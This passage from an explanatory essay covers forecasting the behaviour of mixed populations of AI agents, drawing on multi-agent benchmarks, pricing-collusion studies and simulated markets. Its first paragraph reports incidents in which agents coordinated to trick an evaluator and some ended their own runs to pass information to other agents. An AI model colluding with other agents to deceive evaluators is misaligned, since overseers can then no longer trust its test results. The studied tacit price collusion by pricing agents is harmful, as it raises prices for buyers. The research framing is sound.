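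The forecaster also has to check whether agents can share information during a test, because sharing could make their choices correlated. Duclaux and colleagues cite 2026 reports by OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, on incidents involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face. According to these reports, agents worked together to trick the evaluator, and some ended their own runs to get information for other agents.

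In the fourth step, the wording of the question matters. Suppose an agent thinks X's share is equally likely to be 40% or 80%. For a single encounter, this amounts to a 60% chance of meeting X, so the agent should choose H. A forecaster who asks for the probability that the next partner chooses X will hear 60% and correctly predict H, but one who asks for a plausible value of the share and hears 80% will predict the wrong choice.

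The error rates in the fifth step should be specific to each option. If many row agents favour the letter A, their mistakes won't cancel out across the pool, and a forecast that treats all mistakes as equally likely will predict too little A and too much B.

A long-term forecast also has to account for the column agents' response. In the A/B/H game they have no reason to change, but in the converter game they would switch to Z. The forecaster would then have to repeat the procedure with the new shares.

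### Populations held out from the estimate

For the sixth step, the forecaster should hold out all agents from some developers, or all encounters after a certain date, to test whether the method works for new agents. If the forecaster held out a random sample of encounters instead, the same agents would appear in both parts of the data, and the forecasts could succeed just because agents have stable habits. The forecaster can still measure the new pool's shares and beliefs, since the test is whether the same rule turns them into accurate predictions.

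Melting Pot, a benchmark for agents that learn by trial and error, similarly tests the agents themselves by pairing them with co-players they didn't meet in training. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2024 contest that extended this approach to language models. Twenty-five teams submitted code that guided the same model, the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, through situations such as haggling over prices or deciding whether to join a strike. Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the organisers scored them on 14 new ones with some unfamiliar co-players.

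Each scenario was either a resident scenario, in which most players were copies of the submitted agent and the rest were background players, or a visitor scenario, in which background players were the majority. Resident scenarios can show whether a cooperative group resists newcomers that don't cooperate, and visitor scenarios can show whether an agent adapts to the conventions of a group it joins.

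The average score was 0.426 on a scale from each scenario's theoretical minimum to its maximum, and only five agents clearly beat a simple "rational agent" that the organisers used for comparison. Several participants said their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that the participants had fitted their code to those scenarios. The average is hard to interpret by itself because the theoretical maximum may be out of reach for any agent facing those co-players.

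The contest tested agents in only two population structures, with their copies as either a large majority or a small minority. An agent could do well in both and still behave differently in an even split. Because every team used Gemma 2, the results are also weak evidence about populations built on different models.

*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) shows how much an agent's profit can depend on its partner. The researchers trained pairs of pricing agents with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how profitable each price is in each situation. Agents that played their training partner earned more than 80% of the gain from competitive to monopoly profits. When the researchers paired agents that had trained separately and didn't let them adapt, the agents could earn less than the competitive profit.

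### Building a game from simulations

Luo and colleagues also use empirical game-theoretic analysis, which helps when nobody can write down the payoffs directly. The analyst lists some strategies, simulates every pairing, and enters the average results in a payoff table. The analyst can then look for best replies and equilibria as in any finite game.

This would catch H. If the analyst simulates A, B and H against X and against Y, the table gives each option's payoff at any share of X without further simulation. But the analyst has to include H in the list, and a developer who lists only the actions the agent took in tests against a single type of partner will leave it out.

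Luo and colleagues define strategies that each combine a trained starting policy with a learning speed. They sorted 1,000 trained policies by how much each colluded with its training partner and how well it withstood an opponent playing a best reply to it. This gave ten strategies to compare over 10,000 rounds, or about three months if sellers update prices every 15 minutes.

Each strategy received two scores. The uniform score is its average profit if the opponent is equally likely to use any of the ten strategies. Regret is how much less it earns than the equilibrium payoff when the opponent plays its part of an equilibrium. A strategy can do well on one measure and badly on the other. In a market where one firm had higher costs, that firm's best uniform score was 10.1, on a scale where 0 is the competitive profit and 100 is the monopoly profit. This score came from a policy that colluded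 little and learned fast, but the same policy had one of the highest regrets. A more collusive policy that learned slowly had a uniform score of only 3.1 but no regret, because the low-cost firm's equilibrium strategy consists almost entirely of tough policies.

A forecaster who has estimated the actual population doesn't need either measure, because they can weight the same payoff table by the estimated shares. The equilibrium is still useful for predicting which strategies operators might switch to. Luo and colleagues found equilibria in which firms with equal costs captured about 50% to 70% of the gain from collusion, but collusion did not last when costs were unequal.

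A strategy can also be the choice of a whole model. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) builds games in which each player chooses one of 13 language models, with payoffs estimated from records of earlier play. When a game has several equilibria, the paper computes the result at each one and averages those results, rather than averaging the strategies first. The order also matters in the A/B/H game, where the row player earns 3 in both (A, X) and (B, Y). If the analyst averages the strategies first, half of the encounters become mismatches and the row player seems to earn 1.5.

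Simulating every combination of strategies takes many more runs when more than two agents meet at once. Ten strategies give 55 combinations for two firms and 715 for four. Lee's four models could form 35 different markets, of which Lee ran 11.

### What changes prices in simulated markets?

In Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, whether diversity among pricing agents prevented collusion depended on how the agents differed. Most of the agents used the open reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" agents were prompted to maximize profit over a long period, and "impatient" agents over a short one.

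| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| A patient and an impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience, data or algorithm reduced prices, but a difference in model size had little effect. The larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Percentages are hard to compare across different numbers of sellers because the competitive price changes. In Lee's market, for example, the monopoly price is about 31% above the competitive price with two firms and 54% above it with four.

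Lee's pooled results don't show a general benefit from diversity either. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 and same-model markets 0.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The number of different models is a poor guide, so a forecaster needs to know which agents are in a market and how they differ.

The same model can also behave differently depending on how its operator deploys it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied markets where the cheaper seller gets all the customers, as in the earlier price game. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and chose a new price each period kept prices high when they played copies of themselves. Other agents saw only a summary of their own profits and chose a probability distribution over prices every 25 periods. They moved towards the competitive price when they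 played each other.

In some markets where the two agents had different setups, prices never settled. One agent raised its price to the maximum, and the other learned to charge slightly less and take the customers. The first agent then briefly cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. Both agents could keep their prices above cost this way. A forecast for such a market should describe the cycle, because an average price would hide it and the agents may never charge the equilibrium price.

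Even when learning leads to equilibrium, it may take too long to matter. Bichler and colleagues ran markets of simpler learning programs that learned only from their own profits. The programs took a median of about 600,000 periods to settle near the competitive price, which is about 17 years at one price change every 15 minutes.

There is still little evidence from real markets because, as Keppo and colleagues note, companies adopted language-model pricing too recently to have produced much public data. The closest field evidence concerns older pricing software. Assad and colleagues (2024), as summarized by Lee, found that profit margins at German petrol stations rose when two local competitors both adopted it, but not when only one did. This fits the idea that the mix of sellers matters, although stations that adopted the software may have differed in other ways.

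Real markets also let agents choose whom they deal with. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) provides a simulated market for studying this, where buyers' agents search for sellers' agents, ask questions, negotiate and pay. Because agents can search, the partners they meet can be very different from the market's overall population. For example, if row agents in the A/B/H game could look up each partner's format before choosing, they would never choose H, even in an evenly split market.
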